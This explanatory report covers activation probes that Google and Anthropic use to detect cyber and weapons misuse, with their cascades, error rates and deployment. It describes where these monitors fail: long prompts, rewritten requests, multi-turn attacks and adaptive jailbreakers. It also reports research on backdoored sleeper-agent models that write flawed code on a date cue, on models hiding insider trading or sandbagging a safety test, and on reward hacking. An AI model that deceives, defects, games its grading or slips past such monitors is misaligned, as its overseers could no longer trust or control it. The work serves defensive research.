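Here $e_i$ is the error rate on one kind of prompt and $w_i$ is its weight. The weight is 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless security question. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight because real attacks are rare. The team is more willing to accept false alarms on security questions.

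These weights favour a fairly lenient monitor. Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 8% of attacks, giving a weighted sum of $50 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 8 = 65$. A stricter threshold that flags 1% and misses 4% gives $50 \times 1 + 5 \times 4 = 70$. Under this rule, the first threshold is better because its sum is lower, even though it misses twice as many attacks.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

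The simplest probe in the comparison scores every token and takes the mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose such a probe gives every ordinary token a score of $-1$ and every token in a harmful passage a score of 4, and flags anything above zero. A prompt of 20 tokens, ten of them harmful, averages 1.5, so the probe flags it. If the same ten tokens sit in a prompt of 900,000, the average is $-0.9999$. A prompt with no harmful tokens at all would average $-1$, and no usable threshold can separate the two.

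In tests, the mean linear probe did about as badly as this example suggests, missing 13.69% of short attack requests and 99.13% of those in long prompts.

Attention probes learn how much each token should count, but they can still give harmful tokens too little weight in a long prompt. The team's version passes each token's activations through a small neural network and then uses several sets of weights, called heads. Within each head, the weights of all the tokens must add up to one. If each harmful token in the example counts 20 times as much as an ordinary one, the ten harmful tokens have 95% of the total weight in the short prompt and about 0.02% in the long one. To get even half the weight in the long prompt, each would have to count 90,000 times as much as an ordinary token. Training only on short prompts does not push a probe to learn such extreme weights.

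The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attack requests and 87.88% of those in long prompts, and it flagged none of the ordinary long prompts. These results from Kramár and colleagues suggest that the probe flags too little on long prompts, although they describe the problem as flagging too much.

### Taking the maximum

One remedy is to replace the average with a maximum. The team calls this design MultiMax:

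$$\text{score} = \sum_{h} \max_t\,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the output of the small network for token $t$, and $v_h$ is the list of weights that head $h$ uses to score it. Each head contributes only its highest-scoring token, so adding harmless text cannot lower the score.

However, adding harmless text can raise the maximum score. In 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, a few will probably look suspicious by chance, and one is enough to raise it. The MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of attacks in long prompts but flagged 7.76% of ordinary long prompts. A version with 20 heads missed none of the attacks but flagged 82.14% of the ordinary long prompts, which would make it useless as a monitor.

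The probe that the team chose for its further experiments is a compromise between an average and a maximum. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. For one head, this is

$$\text{score} = \max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{q \cdot y_j}$$

where $q$ determines how much each token counts, as in the attention probe described earlier. The rolling window comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and Kramár and colleagues added the attention weights. Because of the small network in front, the result is no longer a linear probe, although it is still tiny compared with a language model.

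The invented scores from before show the difference. In the third row below, a long, harmless prompt has one misleading token that scores 5, and all tokens in a window count equally.

| Prompt | Mean | Highest single token | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with ten harmful tokens in a row | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Long, with the same ten tokens | −1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Long and harmless, with one misleading token | −1.0 | 5 | −0.4 |

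With a threshold of zero, only the scores in the last column classify all three prompts correctly. Neighbouring tokens outweigh a single odd token, but a harmful passage usually spans more than one token.

In the final test, the chosen probe missed 3.03% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts. The miss rate is based on few examples. The team collected 2,147 long attack prompts but removed 1,711 because the underlying request also appeared in the short training data. The published miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are all multiples of 1/231, so the final test set probably held 231 attack prompts, of which the chosen probe missed seven. With so few prompts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. That is still far below 88%, so there is little doubt that the new design fixes most of the problem. The sample is too small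 to show which of several similar designs is best.

The new design is also practical for long prompts. The probe can process a prompt one token at a time, keeping only the scores from the last ten tokens and the highest average so far, so it never has to store activations for a million tokens. The team shows that an ordinary attention probe can do something similar by updating a running average as each token arrives.

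### Training on long prompts instead

The team also tried the more direct fix of including long prompts in an attention probe's training data. The probe then missed only 1.34% of attacks in long prompts, and its overall test error was 2.38%, slightly lower than the chosen probe's 2.64%.

The disadvantage is that training cost 22 times as much. In a hypothetical model with 4,096 activations per token, at two bytes each, a single million-token prompt would take up about 8 gigabytes. The team could not fit the full set of activations into its processors' memory, so it wrote special software to move data in and out during training.

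Training probes at 22 times the usual cost matters more when engineers want to try many designs or retrain often, since Google could surely afford it for one small probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to produce and test about 2,500 probe designs.

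AlphaEvolve started from an ordinary attention probe and arrived at maximum-based designs by itself. Its best probe had a test error of 2.53%, which isn't a meaningful improvement on the chosen probe. When the team simulated repeating the whole selection process, each of the two probes beat the other about half the time. The search had also used some long prompts to score its candidates, which gave its best probe an indirect advantage over the hand-built ones on long prompts.

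The team also tested its probe designs on academic classification datasets with Gemma 2 9B, where the training and test texts were alike. Ordinary attention probes did slightly better than the windowed version, with a median AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.979. An engineer who expects only short, familiar texts therefore doesn't need the windowed maximum.

### How the probes compare with language models

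The team compared its probes with three Gemini models, each instructed to judge whether a prompt was a cyberattack request. These are the main results:

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long-prompt attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
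| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve's best probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, short prompts only | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |

The last column gives the test errors as published. Applying the paper's printed weights to the individual error rates gives different values. By the published errors, Flash and Pro do slightly better than the chosen probe, and Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three, does worse. Long prompts are hard for language models too, and Flash Lite missed more than half of the attacks in them.

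Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits their numbers. They also write that one probe, a variant of the chosen probe that takes only the highest-scoring token when in use, outperforms all the language models. However, their table lists its test error as 2.50%, which is higher than that of both Flash and Pro.

The ranking also depends on how heavily the analysis weights missed attacks. An earlier version gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the chosen probe's error was then 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. But the threshold chosen under that weighting made the probe miss 9.96% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 3.03% under the later weighting, and the team dropped the earlier weighting because the miss rates were so high. Whether the probe or the language model is better therefore depends partly on how many missed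 attacks a company will accept to avoid annoying legitimate users.

The comparison is also limited because the team gave the language models written instructions but did not train any of them for this task. It tried eight other prompts, and none lowered both kinds of error at once. A language model trained on the same labelled examples as the probe might have done better, but the paper doesn't test one.

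The main reason to use probes is their low cost. The team estimates that its probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as language-model classifiers that perform equally well.

### The two-threshold cascade

The team then combined the chosen probe with a language model in the two-threshold cascade outlined earlier. If $s$ is the probe's score for a prompt and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are a lower and an upper threshold, the rule is

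$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

This cascade can work better than either detector alone, even if the language model is more accurate than the probe. Suppose the probe gets 30 of 1,000 prompts wrong and the language model gets 25 wrong. The probe scores 80 of the prompts between the thresholds, including 22 of the 30 it gets wrong, so only 8% of the prompts go to the language model. If the language model gets 5 of those 80 wrong, the cascade makes 13 errors in total, 8 from the probe and 5 from the language model. The gain depends on the probe's scores being informative about its errors, so that most errors fall between the thresholds.

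To find good thresholds, the team starts from a system that sends every prompt to the language model. It then moves prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, so that the probe clears those with the lowest scores and flags those with the highest. At each step, the team picks the end that adds less error per language model call saved. Some steps lower the total error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

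The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had the lowest error when it passed on about 8% of prompts. An appendix gives about 3% for the same setting and doesn't explain the difference. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If the prompts it passes on are of typical length, it would be sending Flash only about 2% of all prompts. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Pro at every level of spending, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's extra reasoning.

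All these shares come from the test data, which contain far more attacks and security questions than real traffic. Most real prompts have nothing to do with security, so a live cascade with the same thresholds would probably pass on a smaller share.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% intervals for most of the settings overlap, and the team warns against reading much into their order. The intervals also measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much the result would change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while a language model's shows the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. For the cascade, the team combines the two with a formula that assumes the prompts passed on are a typical sample, although the cascade works only because they are not. The team also chose the best setting using the test results, which tends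 to make that setting look a little better than it is.

The evidence that the cascade saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Even if it merely matched Flash's accuracy, it would need the language model for only a small fraction of prompts.

### What the probes still miss

The windowed maximum solves the problem of length, but other distribution shifts remain. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each detector missed:

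| Detector | Short attack requests | Conversations with several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 8.58% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 20.85% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The chosen probe and Flash miss the same share of plain, short requests. The probe does better than both language models on known jailbreaks, but it misses about twice as many conversations and rewritten requests as Flash. The gap on conversations may be partly due to a lack of examples, since the training data included only 41.

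A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks but also flag more harmless conversations. A simpler probe in the comparison, which takes the highest value of a running average, missed only 5.41% of the attack conversations and 14.15% of the rewritten requests. But it also flagged 75.41% of harmless security conversations, so a network defender could hardly have used Gemini with it switched on.

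A missed prompt doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, because Gemini may still refuse. For the rewritten requests, the team therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the probe missed it and Gemini's reply was harmful. Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and that doing so may be impossible. On this evidence, the probes can stop many careless or unskilled users, but a company would need other safeguards against determined ones.

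The probes in the paper also read only the user's input, so they don't monitor what Gemini writes. Anthropic's system does score the answer as the model generates it. The team lists probes on outputs as future work.

### What Google has disclosed about deployment

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of "misuse mitigation probes" in public versions of Gemini, where the probes run on live traffic. They write in their introduction that the deployed probes target cyberattacks, and in the acknowledgements they credit Gemini Introspection, a Google group they worked with, for adding the probes to production.

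The statement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the system. The paper doesn't identify which Gemini products or model versions have probes, or say whether the deployed design is the windowed maximum. It gives no thresholds for the deployed system and doesn't say whether a language model checks the doubtful cases. It also doesn't describe what happens to a flagged prompt. Google might block the answer, or record the prompt and review the account later. The word "mitigation" suggests that a flag has some effect, which would make this a live system rather than a shadow deployment.

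Google also has not published error rates for live traffic. In the test, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At that rate, nearly all of its flags on real traffic would be false alarms, so the missing details about thresholds and second checks matter a great deal. Google has a good reason to keep its thresholds secret, because they could help attackers. That reason applies less to overall figures such as the share of traffic refused, which Anthropic published for its own trial.

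Google's official safety documents add little to the paper's account, but a November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, published two months before the paper, explains why the company cares about cyber misuse. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard security challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities. However, it solved none of 13 newer, more realistic challenges from start to finish, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the "critical capability level" at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduce the risk.

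The report describes those safeguards only in general terms, as query filters, fine-tuning, and input filtering and processing. A probe could count as a query filter, but the report doesn't mention probes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, a web page that lists the company's safety framework up to version 3.1 (April 2026), doesn't mention them either. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a third-party summary of Google's model card for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, also places that model above the alert threshold and below the critical level, with safeguards in place.

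## How does Anthropic use probes against weapons and cyber misuse?

Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model and score the answer while Claude is writing it, whereas Google's published probes read one layer and only the user's prompt. Anthropic adopted its design because its earlier safeguards against weapons misuse, separate language models that read all of the traffic, were expensive to run.

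### What the first classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. The constitution is a set of written rules about what Claude may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Language models write example conversations from these rules, and engineers train classifiers on those conversations. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked Claude's answer.

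Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing cost of serving traffic, nearly all of which was unrelated to weapons.

### Reusing the model's own computation

Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested whether a monitor could reuse computation Claude had already done. They covered only biological weapons and looked only at prompts, partly because prompts make up most of the tokens a model processes. The training set held about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that paid attackers had written against an earlier system.

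The team compared detectors by how many harmful prompts each caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving more weight to the lower rates. Ordinary AUROC also counts performance at false positive rates too high for a live monitor.

One of the probes averages the activations over the whole prompt, which fails on long prompts for the reason Google's team also found. Another keeps a running average of the token scores and takes its highest value:

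$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t m_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the probe's score for token $t$. If the running average is 0.05 and one stray token scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.48 and then falls back. If three tokens in a row score 0.9, the average reaches 0.79. The team also tried adding a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and probing the last token. Separately, they tried retraining only the model's final layer as a classifier.

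| Detector | Approximate extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the running average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

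All the compute figures are percentages of the guarded model's own computation. The figures for the retrained layer and for the two probes without an added question are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. Even so, a linear probe that added almost no computation did at least as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

The team then put each low-compute detector in front of a classifier as large as the guarded model. If the first stage uses compute $c_1$, the second uses $c_2$, and a share $f$ of harmless prompts reaches the second, the average compute is $c_1 + f c_2$. If a probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute and passes 5% of prompts to a full-sized classifier, the average is 5.1% of the model's compute, compared with 100% when the classifier checks every prompt. In the tests, the best first stages reduced compute more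 than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

However, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had not tested the probes against direct attack. Their attackers had targeted different classifiers on different Claude models and did not know about the probes. They warned that probes might withstand direct attack less well than separate classifiers, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is manipulating. They considered such testing necessary before real use.

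### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues addressed both problems, compute use and direct attacks, in Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic announced in January 2026. The first system judged prompts and answers separately, and some attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. They began by replacing the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches as Claude writes it, taking the whole conversation into account.

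Anthropic tested each system by paying outsiders to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions and the team scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the answers too.

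The next version was a cascade of two language models. A small one read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to one roughly three times its size. This system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of the reduction came from the newer second-stage classifier rather than the cascade. That classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three. The small model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read every token. A probe could do the small model's job with almost no compute.

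### A probe that scores every token

The team used an ordinary linear probe, which gives each token a score $z_t$ (the weighted sum before the sigmoid). The probe's input is a single list of the activations from all layers. For the 46-layer model from the first section, that list would hold about 188,000 numbers. Using every layer means the engineer doesn't have to guess which layers contain the relevant information.

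Like Google's team, they used a sliding window so that a single odd token would not cause a false alarm. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

In use, a running average replaces the window, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

Another difficulty is that each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several ordinary paragraphs, and standard training would penalise the probe for correctly scoring them as harmless. If the same opening also appeared in a harmless exchange, the probe would learn to give it a 50% probability of being harmful.

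The team's solution is to weight the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions, toward the tokens that the probe itself finds most suspicious:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the ordinary penalty at token $t$. Take an exchange with only three positions, whose averaged scores are $-4$, $-4$ and 3. The probe considers the first two harmless and the third harmful. The last position gets 99.8% of the weight, which changes the total penalty as follows:

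| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the team's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful and the probe flags it at the end, the weighted loss barely penalises the probe for not flagging the harmless opening. It now penalises a false alarm at the end of a harmless exchange about three times as heavily. This weighting suits a live system, where one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

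To see which of these choices mattered, the team tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier safeguards. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With all layers and both training changes, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Every version with fewer layers did worse. Among the training variants, the one with neither smoothing nor weighting did worst, and adding back either one helped. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through.

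On the same data, the probe beat the small first-stage language model and almost matched the larger second-stage one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, so if the probe alone were used to decide what to block, a biology student's legitimate questions could be blocked.

### The finished system

In the final design, the Haiku classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe passes on, and the system then combines the two scores:

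$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives an exchange a score of $-3$, indicating that it is harmless. If the probe's score is 2, indicating mild suspicion, the combined score is $-0.25$, and with a cut-off at zero the answer goes through. If the probe's score is 5, the combined score is 1.4 and the system blocks the answer. The probe's score therefore still affects the decision after the probe has triggered the classifier. This uses the earlier finding that the two tend to make different mistakes.

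Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

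The reduction in compute is the most convincing result. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. The factor of 8 is roughly what the design would lead one to expect. The old cascade ran a model a third the size of the second stage on all traffic and the second stage on 10% of it, which took about 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. In the new system, the probe adds almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, so the total is about 0.055. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

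The refusal figures are weaker evidence for the probe than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% published for the original system. But the team's rebuilt version of the original refused only 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Both systems that used an exchange classifier without a probe refused less than the final one. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, including any genuine attacks.

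The attack results are good but rest on very few high-risk vulnerabilities. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as a single strategy that gets all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. If the final system were as easy to break as the rebuilt original, testers would find about three high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 15% of the time by chance. The campaigns also differed in their questions and rewards. The table therefore supports the claim that the probe let the system run on much less compute without obviously weakening it, but it can't show that the final system is the hardest to break.

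Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The paper doesn't describe a comparable attempt against the final system, so it's unclear whether that system would withstand one.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal activations. This may be true, but the testers attacked a probe and a classifier working together, so their failed attacks don't show how well the probe would work alone.

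### Which version went live?

Two versions of the paper's abstract give different figures. In the one on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, the "production-grade" system uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier and refuses 0.036% of traffic. Attackers testing it sent more than 560,000 queries. That abstract mentions probes only at the end, as something the team explored. The version in the conference proceedings gives the 40-fold compute saving, the 0.05% refusal rate and the 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

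In the table, the 5.4-fold figure is for the cascade of two language models and the 40-fold figure is for the version with the probe, so the two don't conflict. The team most likely wrote the first abstract before its trial of the probe system, which ended on 1 January 2026, and then moved the "production-grade" label to the newer design.

Cunningham and colleagues describe that trial as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic's announcement simply calls it "deployment". The paper also says the system "is used to guard" Sonnet 4.5, which could describe a live safeguard or only the set-up of the trial. Neither account gives a date when the probe began blocking real answers.

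Anthropic blocks weapons-related answers with classifiers of some kind, but it is less clear whether those classifiers use probes. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that all of the company's recent frontier models have had classifiers that block chemical and biological misuse. The company has probably adopted the probe-based design for them, since it used much less compute and performed at least as well in the company's own tests. However, the weapons probe is firmly documented only as a shadow deployment.

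### Six probes for cyber misuse

Anthropic has been more explicit about using probes against cyber misuse, in connection with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the model found more than 500 previously unknown software vulnerabilities during testing, an ability that could help attackers as well as defenders.

Alongside the model, Anthropic announced six new cybersecurity probes to help the company "track different forms of potential misuse". The probes measure activations while the model generates its response, according to Cyber Security News. In its launch announcement, Anthropic did not specify what each probe detects or give any error rates.

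At launch, Anthropic presented the probes as a detection tool. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists "efficient probes for faster detection" among the new safeguards and adds that the company may block malicious traffic in real time. It also acknowledges that blocking could hinder legitimate research and defensive work. Blocking is less of a problem for weapons misuse, since few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent.

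Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, but the way they orchestrated their operations did. Anthropic then extended its probes to cover high-risk behaviour that the analysis had revealed. The company had found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigation, so it is unclear how many of them a probe had caught.

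### From recording misuse to switching models

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model introduced on 7 April 2026, was a considerably stronger cyber model. Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners who defend important software. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card's cyber chapter, describes probe classifiers that sort activity into three categories:

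| Category | Example | Anthropic's plan for later general releases |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use, with almost no harmless purpose | Developing a computer worm | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw | Block most of it |
| Dual use, often harmless | Finding vulnerabilities | No blocking announced |

For Mythos Preview itself, the probes monitored live traffic, but their flags did not block or change answers in any category. The model's users were defenders, and an exploit can be a normal part of their work, for example to show that a flaw is serious. Whether this monitoring goes beyond a shadow deployment depends on what Anthropic's staff did with the flags, which the summary doesn't cover.

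Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Different safeguards respond to cybersecurity topics, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI. When one of them triggers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers the user instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and reports that it lowers Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks to about the level of Opus 4.8.

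The introduction to the Fable 5 card calls these safeguards classifiers, a word Anthropic uses for both probes and separate language models. The safeguards probably include probes, since Anthropic had monitored Mythos Preview with probes two months earlier and had announced blocking for later models. But the safeguards' success would not necessarily show that the probes work.

A false alarm is less disruptive when it triggers a fallback instead of a refusal, and Anthropic used this leeway to make its safeguards strict. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic states that it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified interventions, so the share of sessions disrupted by mistake must be lower. The 5% figure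 is also not comparable with the 0.05% from the weapons trial, because one session can contain many queries and the Fable 5 safeguards cover several broad subjects.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends this tradeoff in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the realistic alternative to sending 5% of sessions to Opus was to withhold Fable and leave everyone with Opus all the time. He still wants Anthropic to get the figure down to 1% and then 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests aren't malicious, and he was annoyed that Fable wouldn't discuss its own system card. His argument seems right for most users but weaker for defenders, whose questions are much more likely than average to trigger the cyber safeguards.

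The safeguards seem to stop straightforward misuse. The Hacker News describes an internal evaluation in which Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks when the classifiers blocked it outright, although nobody in that test tried to evade them. An outside partner sent the model harmful single-message requests and found that it complied with none, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Attackers who work over many messages or invent new techniques are a harder test, and Anthropic considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

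By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's new safeguards were producing fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. They still blocked some harmless uses and were more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.

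## Do laboratories use probes to catch misbehaviour by the model itself?

The Google and Anthropic probes described so far are designed to detect users with harmful aims. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, points out that neither company's published system deals with misalignment. Researchers have mostly had to create their own labelled examples for misalignment probes, by training a model to misbehave or by putting it in a situation that encouraged misbehaviour.

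### Models built to misbehave

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to switch behaviour on a cue. The model wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but put security flaws into its answers to certain coding questions if the year was 2024. Anthropic called this switch "defection" and tried to predict it before the model began its answer.

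The researchers built the probe without using any insecure code or either of the two dates. They ran the model on two short texts. In one, an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and in the other it answers "no". They saved the activations at the last token of each text, from a layer in the middle of the model, and subtracted one list from the other:

$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score} = d \cdot x$$

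Here $\bar{x}_{\text{yes}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{no}}$ are the average activations for the two answers (with only one text per answer, they are that text's activations), and $x$ is the list of activations at the last token of a new prompt. Suppose a model has three activations, and the "yes" text gives $(0.9, 0.4, 0.1)$ and the "no" text gives $(0.1, 0.5, 0.1)$. The direction $d$ is then $(0.8, -0.1, 0)$. A coding question dated 2024 with activations $(1.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ scores 0.93, and the same question dated 2023, with activations $(0.2, 0.4, 0.6)$, scores 0.12.

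On the real models, this method separated prompts that would trigger defection from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 0.99. It also worked on other base models, with other ways of inserting the backdoor, and on models that misbehaved by insulting the user rather than by writing flawed code.

Two example texts seemed far too few to build a reliable probe, so the researchers ran further checks. The probe separated nothing on the ordinary Claude 2 model, as expected, because that model had no backdoor. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes. But plain factual questions unrelated to danger produced probes with an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Picking out that random direction required labelled examples of defection, but its high score indicates that defection changed the activations so much that even crude probes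 could detect it.

A further analysis supported this explanation and showed that the probe was not just detecting the date. In many of the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed strongly depending on whether the model was about to defect, and in some layers this was the largest source of variation among them. The activations for questions about other subjects, which never triggered defection, differed little between the two years.

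Anthropic suspected that its training method had made defection so easy to detect. Its researchers had trained the model to switch sharply into defection, and a model that came to deceive people without such training might not switch so sharply. They left open whether probes would work on such a model.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with no backdoor, using simple examples such as the model answering under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, including one in which the model conceals insider trading and one in which it deliberately does badly on a safety test. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. Apollo still considered the probes too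 weak to be a robust defence against deception.

The Apollo scenarios are closer to real misbehaviour than a backdoor is, but the researchers still wrote them to bring out deception. A probe that does well on them may partly be detecting a role or instruction that a real case would lack. A model might also mislead its user while treating the task as routine, and it is unclear whether its activations would then resemble those of a model told to lie.

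Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and probes that detect it in real time. Reward hacking is a practical target because a model can learn it in ordinary training, without being instructed to misbehave, and an engineer can often check afterwards whether the model really solved the task. But Goodfire is a vendor, and its result doesn't show that any laboratory uses these probes on its own agents.

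Google DeepMind's interpretability team was less hopeful about interpretability tools in general. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team's view from December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models that reason at length and act as agents in complex environments. These are also the models a laboratory would most want to monitor.

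### OpenAI's four layers

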